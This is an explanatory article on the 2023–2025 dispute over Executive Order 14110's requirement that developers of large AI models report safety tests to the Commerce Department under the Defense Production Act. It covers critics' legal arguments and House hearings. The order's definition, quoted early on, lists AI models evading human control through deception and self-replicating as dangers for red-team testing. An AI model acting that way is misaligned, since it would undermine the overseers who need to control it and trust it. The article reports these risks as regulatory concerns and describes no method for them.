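# Opposition to AI safety reporting under the Defense Production Act, 2023 and 2024

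## What the 2023 order required and how the Defense Production Act came in

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which set US federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI), on 30 October 2023. President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It cannot create new legal powers, so each instruction must rest on the Constitution or a law that Congress has passed. One part of Biden's order required the developers of the largest AI models to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the Commerce Department. For that part, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct, fund and gather information from private industry for national defense.

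Republican officials, venture capitalists, trade associations and free-market groups opposed this reporting requirement until its repeal. They argued that the Defense Production Act did not allow it, that Biden had bypassed Congress, and that the reports would burden startups and developers who publish their models for anyone to use. Much of the dispute concerns the wording of one section of the order and one section of the Act.

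### The models the order covered

The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) runs to 36 pages and covers subjects from workers' rights and privacy to the government's own use of AI. The reporting requirement, section 4.2(a), takes up a few hundred words. It came first in the list of actions in the White House's signing-day summary, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023). According to Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023), the order codified voluntary commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies had made to the White House in July 2023.

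Section 4.2(a) applied to companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks. "Dual-use" is a term from export control, where it describes goods with both civilian and military uses. The order's definition has a technical half and a half about danger. On the technical side, the model learns from broad data, generally without human labels on that data, contains at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and works across a wide range of contexts. On the side of danger, it performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy or public health, or someone could easily modify it to do so. The order gives three examples:

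- making it substantially easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- evading human control or oversight through deception.

Safeguards did not exempt a model from the definition. A chatbot that refused to discuss nerve agents would still count if the underlying model had the relevant knowledge and met the other conditions. Even so, Covington's *Biden administration releases artificial intelligence executive order* (2023), an early law firm analysis, said the requirements might not affect most AI systems.

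### What companies had to report

The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to begin requiring information "on an ongoing basis". Three of the four required items concerned models, and the fourth concerned computing hardware.

Companies had to report any current or planned work on training, developing or producing a dual-use foundation model, so the requirement could apply before a model existed. Their reports had to cover the physical and cybersecurity protections around the training process.

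They also had to report who owned and who possessed the model's weights, and how they protected them. Weights are the numerical parameters that determine how a model responds to an input. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, which makes them the most valuable thing to steal. Some developers publish their weights, making the model "open-weight", though such models are usually called "open source" in the political debate. Section 4.2(a) did not prohibit publishing weights.

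The order also required companies to report the results of red-team testing, meaning structured attempts to find flaws and dangerous behavior in an AI system, and to describe what they had done to meet safety objectives. The tests were eventually to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any tests they had conducted on four dangers: help with biological weapons, discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, use of the model to influence real or virtual events, and the model's potential to replicate or spread itself. This interim duty covered only tests that a company "has conducted" and did not separately require companies to run them, although Covington summarized the order as requiring red-teaming as well as reporting.

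The hardware reporting requirement applied to any individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, even if it trained no models. Each had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

Section 4.2(a) contains no approval step. It gave Commerce no power to license a model, set a minimum test score or delay a release, and a developer that had reported poor results could still release its model without breaching the section. The administration's statements sometimes suggested otherwise. Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that Ben Buchanan, who advised the White House on AI, told an interviewer that officials wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies had to "meet that bar". Readers could easily take this to mean that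 models needed approval before release, but the text of the reporting requirement sets no such bar.

### The reporting threshold

Whether a model could help build a weapon is hard to judge before anyone has trained it. The order therefore paired its definition with numbers that a company could check in advance. Until Commerce set technical conditions of its own, it had to require reports for any model or cluster above these limits:

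| What the limit applied to | Reporting threshold |
|---|---|
| Most models | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| Models that learn mainly from biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| Computing clusters | Capacity of 10^20 operations a second, in one data center, with network links above 100 gigabits a second |

An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The threshold for models is based on the total number of operations used in training, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

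A cluster exactly at the reporting limit, running continuously at its theoretical maximum, would take a million seconds, or just under twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations, the general limit for models. Real clusters run below their maximum and would take longer. The limit for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genetic code, is a thousand times lower, and the same cluster at full speed would pass it in about 17 minutes. The order gives no reason for the lower limit, but it probably reflects the order's concern with biological weapons.

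Few companies came near these thresholds. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency in charge of the reports, proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024), it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds as of September 2024, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It added that the threshold for models was higher than the computation used to train all or virtually all models then in use. BIS expected the number of companies to grow as the technology advanced. The order told Commerce to update the technical conditions regularly, which could have raised or lowered the thresholds. The proposal kept 10^26 for general models, put biological models into a separate survey and raised the networking threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits a second.

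### The Defense Production Act and section 705

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950 so that the Truman administration could meet the industrial demands of the Korean War. It originally had seven parts, or titles, including powers to requisition property and to control prices and wages. Nicastro (2024), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, told a House subcommittee that four of them lapsed in 1953. The remaining three do quite different things.

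Title I, on priorities and allocations, lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them before other customers' orders. The Defense Department places about 300,000 of these priority orders a year. Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. Title III lets the president offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and other aid to expand domestic production of things needed for national defense. Title VII contains general provisions, including the Act's definitions, rules for voluntary agreements with industry and the power to collect information.

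Most public discussion of the Act concerns Titles I and III. The Trump and Biden administrations both used it during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it gave vaccine contracts priority, and the government has also used it to relieve a shortage of baby formula. These uses were possible because the Act defines "national defense" broadly. Congress added emergency preparedness to the definition in 1994, the protection of critical infrastructure in 2003 and homeland security in 2009. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from Georgetown University's CSET, argued that the law is not limited to military equipment and that its application to AI "can be substantial". Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, and the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) counts at least 53 renewals. During the dispute over AI reporting, most of the Act was due to expire on 30 September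 2025.

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code, lets the president obtain information and require reports from any person, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as may be necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act. In 2003, Congress extended this power to studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Officials must first define the scope and purpose of an inquiry and make sure that no federal agency already holds adequate data. The government must keep a company's answers confidential if the company asks, unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defense. A person who willfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

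BIS has long used section 705 to survey defense-related industries. The surveys normally cover topics such as employment, supply chains, finances, production and research, and some include industry-specific questions. BIS made the AI reports part of the same program. It reasoned that makers of military equipment, intelligence sensors and cybersecurity software were building AI into their products, so the government needed to know which models existed and whether they were reliable and secure. The main legal question became whether section 705 authorized the AI reporting requirement.

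Section 4.2(a) of the order cites the DPA as a whole and does not mention section 705, and in March 2024 Nicastro was still calling it a "presumed invocation" of Title VII. BIS explicitly relied on section 705 in the proposed rule six months later. But section 4.2(a) fits no other part of the Act. It did not require any company to accept a contract, build a model, change a product or give up computing power, and it offered no funding. BIS did say that the reports could help the government decide whether to stimulate the development of particular models, but stimulating development would have been a further step with its own legal requirements.

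Subsections (c) and (d) of section 4.2 told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models and to check the identity of foreign account holders. Biden based those rules on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a law on threats from abroad, rather than on the DPA.

### The January 2024 survey

The 90-day deadline was 28 January 2024. On 26 January, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. On 29 January, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) said that the administration had used the DPA to "compel" developers of the most powerful systems to report vital information, especially safety test results, and that owners of large clusters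 also had to report.

The announcement shows that the duty was in force, but it is weaker evidence of what the government had received. It came three days after the survey went out, and Boak reported the same day that the administration "will start implementing" the requirement. BIS later confirmed that it had collected information through the survey. The companies had agreed on categories of safety tests but did not yet have to follow a common standard, so different developers' results might not have been comparable.

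In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the exercise more modestly, as a "pilot survey", in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), its press release for the proposed rule. The label fits in that BIS now wanted to replace a single questionnaire with regular reports, but answering had been compulsory from the start. The rule was still a proposal when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

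| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| 26 January 2024 | BIS sends its mandatory survey to AI developers |
| 29 January 2024 | The White House announces that developers must now report |
| 12 March 2024 | A House subcommittee holds a hearing on renewing the DPA |
| 9 September 2024 | BIS releases its proposed rule, with official publication on 11 September |
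| 11 October 2024 | The period for public comments on the proposed rule ends |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |

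## The attorneys general's letter and the dispute over legal authority

Critics attacked the legal basis of the reporting requirement soon after Biden signed the order, and criticism grew as the January 2024 deadline approached. On 2 February 2024, one week after BIS sent out its survey, 20 Republican state attorneys general objected in a letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. They argued that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to help the government obtain goods for national defense, and that Biden was using it to supervise the development of a technology. BIS published its full legal justification seven months later, in the proposed rule.

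### The letter

The letter was a public comment to NIST, the standards agency, which had asked for information to help it carry out its tasks under the order. The attorneys general, who are their states' chief legal officers and often challenge federal policies together in court, used the comment to object to the order itself. Sean Reyes of Utah led the group. According to a press release from the Utah Attorney General, the other signatories came from the South (Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Louisiana, Mississippi, Oklahoma, South Carolina, Tennessee, Texas, Virginia and West Virginia), the Midwest and Great Plains (Iowa, Kansas, Missouri, Nebraska, North Dakota and South Dakota) and the Mountain West (Idaho and Montana).

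The attorneys general urged Raimondo not to centralize control over AI or create barriers to entry for new companies, according to Route Fifty's *States clash over what responsible AI looks like*. They also asked the administration to work with Congress and the states on bipartisan solutions.

In passages that Fox News published, the attorneys general wrote that the order gave Commerce a "gatekeeping function" over AI development. They called the reporting requirements "merely a pretext" for finding out who was developing AI models and pressuring those developers to satisfy the administration. They warned of political censorship. They also complained of a "governmental black box", because the administration had not explained how it would use the information.

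Some of these charges fit the order poorly. Section 4.2(a) did not make the government a gatekeeper, because it had no approval step. The attorneys general also objected to mandatory testing, but until NIST issued its guidance, companies had to report only tests they had already run. In late January, a Commerce spokesperson described the requirement as an "information-gathering exercise" about "a limited set of advanced models" (Chatterjee and Bordelon, 2024, *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order*, Politico).

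The complaint about a black box was stronger. Section 4.2(a) gives its purpose as the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure. There was little other explanation in February 2024. The confidentiality rules in section 705 protect trade secrets, but they make it harder for outsiders to check how officials use the reports.

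### The claim that the Act is about production

The attorneys general accepted that the president can use the Act to order the production of materials for military defense, but denied that it lets him supervise how private companies develop a new technology.

Free-market critics had made much the same argument in January. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Chatterjee and Bordelon that the Act was about production and "not restriction", citing its title. Carl Szabo, general counsel of the tech trade association NetChoice, called the reporting requirement a "clear violation of executive authority" and expected "a swift rebuke from the courts".

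Taken literally, this claim is too narrow. Congress has extended the Act's definition of national defense well beyond military goods, and parts of the Act restrict companies. Since 1988, the Exon-Florio amendment to the Act has let the president block foreign takeovers that threaten national security. Congress has made that power permanent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950*. But critics can fairly point out that Congress wrote the takeover power into the Act explicitly and has not given the president an equally explicit power to supervise the safety of commercial technology.

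Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, raised a different objection in January. He told Politico that "there's not a national emergency" on AI and that regulating AI was "not necessarily" what the Act was made for. Rounds had worked closely with the Democratic majority leader, Chuck Schumer, to draft some AI legislation.

The White House declined to tell Politico why it had used the Act. Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, had recently defended the choice at a public event, saying there was "no kidding" a national security concern. This did not fully answer Rounds's point, since a security concern can exist without an emergency. The wording of section 705 determines whether that difference matters.

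### Chilson's three reasons

Neil Chilson gave the fullest version of the critics' case on 21 March 2024, when he testified at a House subcommittee hearing on "White House Overreach on AI". He was head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, and a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission. In *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (Chilson, 2024), he accepted that the president could direct how the government itself used AI, but argued for three reasons that the Defense Production Act could not support section 4.2(a).

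Chilson argued that the AI reports would not increase production and that the added burden might discourage companies from building large models. He said the government typically uses the Act to have its contracts filled first or, less often, to pay for new capacity. Section 4.2(a) instead demanded confidential documents, on an "ongoing" basis, from companies that might have no government contracts. He correctly identified section 705 as the most likely legal basis, six months before BIS confirmed it, but said officials mostly used that section to find out where industry needed more capacity so that they could fund it under Title III.

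The Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws, and Chilson argued that if Congress chose to take its time on AI, the president could not step in and regulate with "merely a general reference" to the Act. He cited a tracker that listed 78 active bills on AI.

Chilson saw no emergency and no threat to supply. He pointed out that AI had developed over decades and that the United States was ahead. He acknowledged that the order mentioned security risks from biotechnology and cyberattacks, but argued that the Act deals only with the risk that American industry might be unable to supply what national defense and disaster recovery require. Nobody had identified a shortage of AI, and the order itself described AI capabilities as advancing at "rapid speed".

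The point about supply is the strongest of these, because Chilson took it from the Act's statement of purpose. However, section 705 does not require a shortage. Officials may need to survey an industry to find out whether there is one, and, as BIS later argued, a plentiful product may still be too unreliable for military use.

His point about Congress depends on what section 705 means. If it covers the AI reports, Congress has already given the president this power, and 78 unpassed bills do not take it away. Otherwise, Biden had no authority for the requirement, whether or not Congress was considering any bills. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, gave a practical reason for presidential action, but not a legal one, when he told Politico that a "non-functional Congress" left a choice between watching the boat sink and finding ways to make it move.

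### The Mercatus analysis

The most detailed legal criticism came in January 2025, shortly before the repeal, from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University. In *Executive Orders on AI*, Mehra (2025) conceded that the broad language of section 705 "would grant the president significant discretion" to require reports from AI developers. But she argued that the president can demand only information that is necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act, so the information must serve one of the Act's purposes.

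Mehra used the Act's history to support her reading of it. President Eisenhower used the Act to increase mining for the national stockpile, President Ford to speed up the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, and Presidents Trump and Biden to obtain vaccine materials. In her account, these uses all dealt with tangible goods and real or foreseeable crises, whereas section 4.2(a) sought "abstract knowledge" about a product that was not scarce. She also thinks that Trump exceeded his authority under the Act when he ordered meat-processing plants to stay open during the pandemic, and that Biden did so when he used it for baby formula. Her reading is consistent, but narrower than the one on which presidents of both parties have acted.

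She expected three lines of court decisions to cause problems for the order:

- In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court rejected President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War. Mehra cited it to show that courts do not simply accept a president's view of his own powers. It is an imperfect comparison, because Truman did not rely on a statute for the seizure and Biden did rely on one.
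- Under the major questions doctrine, courts hesitate to find a power of great economic or political significance in a law that does not clearly grant it. Mehra thought that courts might extend the doctrine from agency rules to executive orders. She had no figures for the cost of the AI reports, though, and BIS estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.
- In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a federal appeals court reviewed an order by President Clinton on government procurement. Mehra took from it the principle that an order needs a clear "nexus", or connection, to the purposes of the law behind it.

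Mehra suggested that Trump could still lawfully use the Act to require AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities, to guard against foreign adversaries. Such an order would have to show a concrete connection to defense capabilities, address specific threats and serve tangible defense needs.

This concession greatly narrows the disagreement. If a president can demand some safety information under the Act, the main problem with Biden's order is its stated purpose. Mehra criticized the order for relying on broad concerns such as discrimination, fraud and the displacement of workers, but the passage she quoted on those harms comes from the order's introduction. Section 4.2(a), which contains the reporting requirement, refers to national defense and critical infrastructure, and the definition of the models it covers gives weapons, cyberattacks and the evasion of human control as examples.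 Her criticism therefore applies better to the order as a whole than to the reporting requirement.

### The government's justification

BIS set out its legal reasoning in the Federal Register in September 2024, starting with the Act's definition of national defense, which covers "programs for military and energy production or construction", along with "homeland security, stockpiling, space, and any directly related activity". BIS did not quote the next sentence, which adds emergency preparedness and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration", although doing so would have helped its case. The Act defines infrastructure as critical if its loss would badly damage national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order used very similar words for the dangers that made a model "dual-use".

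BIS then quoted the key words of section 705 (50 U.S.C. 4555). Subsection (a) lets the president require reports from "any person as may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to enforce or administer the Act. This power "includes the authority to obtain information in order to perform industry studies" of how well American industry can "support the national defense".

The Act gives this power to the president. BIS explained that an earlier executive order had delegated it to the Commerce Department, which had passed it on to BIS.

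Finally, BIS explained why defense planning required the information. It gave four reasons:

- **Availability to defense suppliers.** The government needed to know how many companies were developing dual-use foundation models, or had the hardware to do so, and what kinds of models they were. It could then decide whether to stimulate development.
- **Reliability.** A model that behaves unpredictably could cause injury or death when a supplier builds it into military equipment. Officials wanted to see how companies had trained and tested their models.
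- **Protection from attack.** An enemy might disable or manipulate a model. The government needed to know about companies' cybersecurity before it relied on their products.
- **Preparation for adversaries' use.** Hostile states or other groups might use the models to develop weapons. Test results on dangerous capabilities would show whether the government had to invest in countermeasures or in better safeguards against theft and misuse.

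The first three reasons answer Chilson's claim that the reports had nothing to do with supply. They treat supply as a question of quality and security as well as quantity. They also rely on BIS's prediction that dual-use foundation models "could" further improve the products of defense companies already using AI. BIS cited examples such as Shield AI's test flights of AI-piloted aircraft, but it did not show that the systems in its examples came near the reporting threshold.

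The fourth reason is the hardest to connect to production. Evidence that a model could help someone make a biological weapon concerns a threat more than what industry can supply. BIS connected the two by citing possible spending on defenses, and its argument is stronger because the definition includes homeland security. But a critic could fairly say that collecting such evidence comes close to supervising the technology, which the attorneys general had objected to.

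### Does section 705 require an emergency?

The Defense Production Act does not require the president to declare an emergency, or find that one exists, before he asks for information. Under the U.S. Code, this power to request information applies while the Act is in effect and for two years afterwards. Mehra quotes another provision of the Act, which refers to defense requirements "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency".

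In 1992, after signing a renewal of the Act, President George H. W. Bush objected to section 705, saying that collecting industrial data from companies in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers, according to Bullock (2024) in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*. Bush's objection shows that discomfort with this power predates the dispute over AI. It also suggests that he understood the law to allow such collection.

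Rounds may have been right that there was no emergency, but the reporting requirement did not depend on one. His other remark, that Congress did not make the Act for this purpose, is harder to answer because it concerns how presidents should use a broadly worded law, and the text of section 705 does not settle that.

### Do "industry studies" cover continuing safety reports?

The critics have a better case on this point. The sentence on industry studies describes what the power "includes", so it reads as an example of the general power rather than a limit on it. It sets no maximum length for a study. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, concluded that nothing in the Act prevents continuous surveys.

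Bullock acknowledges that past practice was different. BIS had mainly used section 705 for one-off surveys, each of which examined a particular industry over a limited period and ended in a long written assessment. BIS had assessed the AI industry once before, in 1994. The January 2024 survey was also a single questionnaire, but its questions about dangerous capabilities were less typical.

The proposed rule went further and would have required companies to report every quarter, with no end date. A company that no longer met the conditions would have had to keep filing until it had submitted seven quarterly reports confirming no changes. BIS described this as an "ongoing assessment" that would keep the government's information current for policy decisions.

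Novelty does not make a rule unlawful, but section 705 also requires officials to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before they begin it. The proposed rule listed topics that BIS had to cover but stated that its questions "may not be limited to" them. A company could have argued that an inquiry with no end date and no fixed list of subjects lacked a defined scope. BIS could have pointed to its long explanation of why it needed the data. Neither argument is obviously wrong, and the outcome could have depended on what BIS asked.

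The content of the reports is easier to justify than their frequency. Tests of a model's reliability show whether defense suppliers can safely use it, and details of its cybersecurity show whether an enemy could interfere with it. Both kinds of information belong in a study of what industry can contribute to national defense.

### What independent lawyers concluded

Bullock sided most clearly with the government. He called the critics' concerns about presidential power "legitimate and understandable" but "not legally sound". He noted that presidents of both parties had used the Act for purposes with no direct link to defense production, such as supplying California with natural gas during its 2000–2001 energy crisis. In July, *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, 2024) had listed the Act among the most promising existing laws for overseeing AI. Bullock also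 welcomed the proposed rule as policy, so he was not neutral about its merits.

He drew on a 2021 paper by James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces. Baker called section 705 "clearly written" and its authority "strong". He also predicted that using it to collect information from AI companies would meet with "challenge and controversy". Baker wrote two years before Biden's order, so he was not taking sides in the dispute over it.

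In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued that Title VII, which contains section 705, is a "potpourri" of provisions meant to help administer the Act. In their view, Congress gave the title a marginal role and did not intend it for governing advanced AI. They wrote in May 2026, when the Trump administration was considering a government review of new models before release, and concluded that compelled disclosure of a model "does not fit neatly into any DPA authorities".

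Ball and Frazier's conclusion does not directly apply to the Biden requirement. Handing over a model for officials to examine is a larger demand than reporting test results, and they accept that Commerce can use Title VII to assess industrial capabilities. They cite Mehra's brief on the Act's original purpose. Ball works at the Mercatus Center and Frazier at the Abundance Institute, so their article adds less independent support for the critics than a list of names might suggest.

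### Lawsuits and courts

No court ruled on the reporting requirement before Trump revoked the order in January 2025, although Szabo had predicted a "swift rebuke from the courts." No one appears to have sued over the requirement itself.

In November 2023 the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group linked to the Koch political network, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for records showing the Commerce Department's "statutory authority" to require the reports (Americans for Prosperity Foundation, 2024). It sent a related request to NIST. When neither agency answered in time, it sued both for the records in a federal court in Washington on 10 January 2024.

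The group asked the court to make the agencies search for the records and release them. It did not ask the court to decide whether Biden had exceeded his powers, although the headline of its announcement, Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach* (2024), could give the impression of a direct challenge. Even a complete victory would therefore have left the reporting requirement in place.

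Most of the objectors had nothing to report, which is one reason no one challenged the requirement in court. A person who sues in federal court must normally show that the rule harms them. Bullock thought that a lawsuit would probably have to come from one of the leading AI companies, and none seemed inclined to bring one. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already promised to share similar information voluntarily, asked for changes to the proposed rule but did not object to mandatory reporting in principle. Their silence on the legal question shows that they could accept the requirement, but it is weak evidence that the requirement was lawful.

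A challenge might have been easier to win after June 2024, when the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, the decades-old practice in which courts generally accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. In January, Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists had told Chatterjee and Bordelon that the pending case could end the practice, with a "potentially huge" effect on the AI order. After the ruling, judges would have had to interpret section 705 themselves, although the words "in his discretion" would still have favored the president.

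The major questions doctrine has become more relevant since Mehra wrote. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, notes that the Supreme Court recently used it to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. That ruling makes it more plausible that courts would apply the doctrine to presidential action under a broadly worded security law. Still, tariffs on a large share of American trade have a much greater economic effect than requiring reports from a handful of companies.

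### The Act and AI since the repeal

In February 2026 the Trump administration threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, an AI company that did not want the military to use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), officials told the company they could invoke the Act to use its software without its agreement.

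Rozenshtein thought Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which lets the president compel companies to accept government contracts. He called this "orders of magnitude more coercive" than the reporting requirements that Republicans had described as overreach. He also thought Biden's use of the Act made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all.

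The threat fits the attorneys general's description of the Act better than Biden's requirement did, since the Pentagon wanted a product for military use. It also supports the first of BIS's four reasons. In 2024 BIS predicted that the defense industry would need access to large general-purpose models, while Chilson saw no threat to the supply of AI. Less than two years after his testimony, the government and a leading developer were openly disputing the terms of that supply.

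The administration chose a voluntary approach to safety information. Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that led to a framework for developers to disclose information about advanced models and submit them for review before release. An administration official said the framework was complete by 1 August, according to Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), which asked the Commerce Department for the full text.

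## Republican hearings and questions in Congress

House Republicans questioned the reporting requirement at a series of hearings between December 2023 and June 2024. As the majority party, they chose the subjects and most of the witnesses. They repeated much of the legal case that the attorneys general and free-market groups had made, and argued that Congress should decide how to oversee AI. They also raised practical concerns that the Commerce Department might fail to protect companies' secrets and that later presidents might use the same power for other purposes.

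### Cathy McMorris Rodgers in December 2023

House Energy and Commerce Committee chair Cathy McMorris Rodgers of Washington State called Biden's use of the Defense Production Act inconsistent at a December 2023 hearing with administration officials, according to Axios. She said he had used its emergency powers for AI but not to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor production. She also thought the order was too broad. Its definition included risks to health, safety, the economy and security, which in her view moved the country toward "a permission based approval process".

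Saif Khan, a senior adviser at the Commerce Department, replied that the department was only gathering information. Section 4.2(a) supports this, because it had no approval step. The definition was broad, as McMorris Rodgers said, but the reporting threshold kept the number of affected companies small.

Her complaint about permits was more about Biden's priorities than his powers. It also assumed that the Act could have sped up permits, and witnesses at a hearing three months later disagreed about whether it could. Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, said the Act already offered ways to get past some permitting hurdles. Jeffrey Nadaner, who had administered the Act at the Pentagon, wanted Congress to add faster permitting to it. Both statements are in the hearing transcript, the House Financial Services Committee's *Mission Critical* (2024).

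Senator Mike Rounds was milder in comments to reporters the same month. Axios reported that he accepted Biden had good intentions but said "we'd like to do this with legislation".

### The hearing on renewing the Act

The House Financial Services Committee oversees the DPA. On 12 March 2024, its national security subcommittee held the committee's first general hearing on the Act in more than a decade, to prepare for the Act's scheduled expiry on 30 September 2025. Members spent most of the hearing on weapons production, shipbuilding and China's control of critical minerals.

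In his opening statement, the chairman, Blaine Luetkemeyer of Missouri, listed the recent uses of the Act and described the AI requirement as more controversial than Biden's use of the law to support domestic production of medicines. He also entered into the record the *Letter for the Record AFPF on the Defense Production Act* (2024), in which the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, accused the administration of stretching "a rarely used but very coercive provision" to regulate AI without Congress.

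Young Kim, a California Republican, noted that Biden was using Title VII's information-gathering power on an industry that had not been subject to the Act's other powers, and asked whether any president had done this before. Luke Nicastro of the Congressional Research Service answered that the Commerce Department had historically used Title VII to assess the industrial base. To his knowledge, it had never used the title for AI, although, as Bullock noted, BIS had assessed the AI industry in 1994.

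Tucker had already told the subcommittee that both Trump and Biden had used the possibility of mandatory information requests to get voluntary agreements from industry. Administrations of both parties therefore knew about the power, even if few members of Congress had paid attention to it.

Nadaner, by then an executive at the defense software company Govini, thought surveys were out of date. He said commercial users could look up a supply chain's capabilities on a laptop, and that federal law already required agencies to prefer commercial products. A commercial database may show who supplies which chips or software, but it is much less likely to hold a developer's unpublished safety tests or its plans for the next training run.

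Luetkemeyer also asked whether Congress should narrow the Act. Nadaner suggested limiting it to military systems and what society needs to function, such as electricity and water. Roger Zakheim of the Ronald Reagan Institute wanted to return to the original definition of national defense and put "the 'D' back in the DPA". Tucker disagreed, saying that the same industries supply soldiers and civilians and that the Act had always dealt with both.

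Nadaner and Zakheim were mainly concerned about spending on things like clean energy, but a narrower definition of national defense would also have weakened the case for the AI reports. BIS later relied partly on homeland security to justify asking whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Under a narrower definition, that question would have been harder to defend than questions about the reliability of models in military equipment. No one at the hearing proposed letting the Act lapse.

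### Nancy Mace's hearing on "White House Overreach"

Nine days later, Nancy Mace of South Carolina held a hearing on Biden's AI order. She chaired the House Oversight Committee's subcommittee on cybersecurity, information technology and government innovation. Three of the four witnesses were critics of the order: Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute, and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute. The Democrats invited the fourth, Nicol Turner Lee, director of the Center for Technology Innovation at the Brookings Institution.

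According to the transcript of the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), Mace cited the attorneys general and called the use of the DPA "executive overreach and, quite frankly, illegal". She said Congress had deliberately moved slowly on AI and had not authorized the administration to regulate it differently from other technologies. She feared that the reporting duty would scare off new developers or drive them abroad, and that the United States would lose its lead over China. Thierer added that nothing in the order would bind China, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates.

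Mace argued that the Act gives the president extraordinary powers for wars and emergencies, but AI "is not going to go away anytime soon", so the new powers had "no logical sunset". The order set no end date for the reports, and the proposed rule would have made them permanent. However, most of the Act was due to expire in 18 months unless Congress renewed it, and any president could revoke the order, as Trump did ten months after the hearing. Congress had renewed the Act at least 53 times, so Mace had reason not to count on its expiry.

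No one from the Commerce Department or the White House testified, which left the hearing poorly informed. Mace asked whether the department had begun to carry out the DPA provisions. Chilson had heard only of a request to some companies in mid-December. No one mentioned the mandatory survey that BIS had sent in January.

William Timmons, another South Carolina Republican, asked whether chief executives or board members could go to prison if a company failed to report. Thierer replied that nobody had answers to such questions. Section 705 allows a prison sentence for a person who willfully fails to comply, but it was fair to ask who that person would be in a large company.

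Tim Burchett of Tennessee asked whether a president had ever used the DPA to extract information from companies. Thierer and Chilson said they knew of no earlier case. But Nicastro had described such cases to the other subcommittee nine days before, and Chilson had discussed earlier uses of section 705 to find gaps in industrial capacity in his written testimony. Chilson also warned that the order's definition of AI could cover insurance models and common financial tools. This was a reasonable criticism of other parts of the order, but the reporting requirement applied only to very large models and computing clusters.

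### Secrets in a department that had been hacked

Mace asked the witnesses whether they trusted the Commerce Department with information about the most powerful AI systems. She said hackers had broken into Secretary Gina Raimondo's email account the previous year. The Washington Times (2024) called it a devastating hack that had compromised the emails of department personnel. Thierer and Chilson said they did not trust the department, Turner Lee said she did, and Huddleston said only that government and others needed to discuss better cybersecurity.

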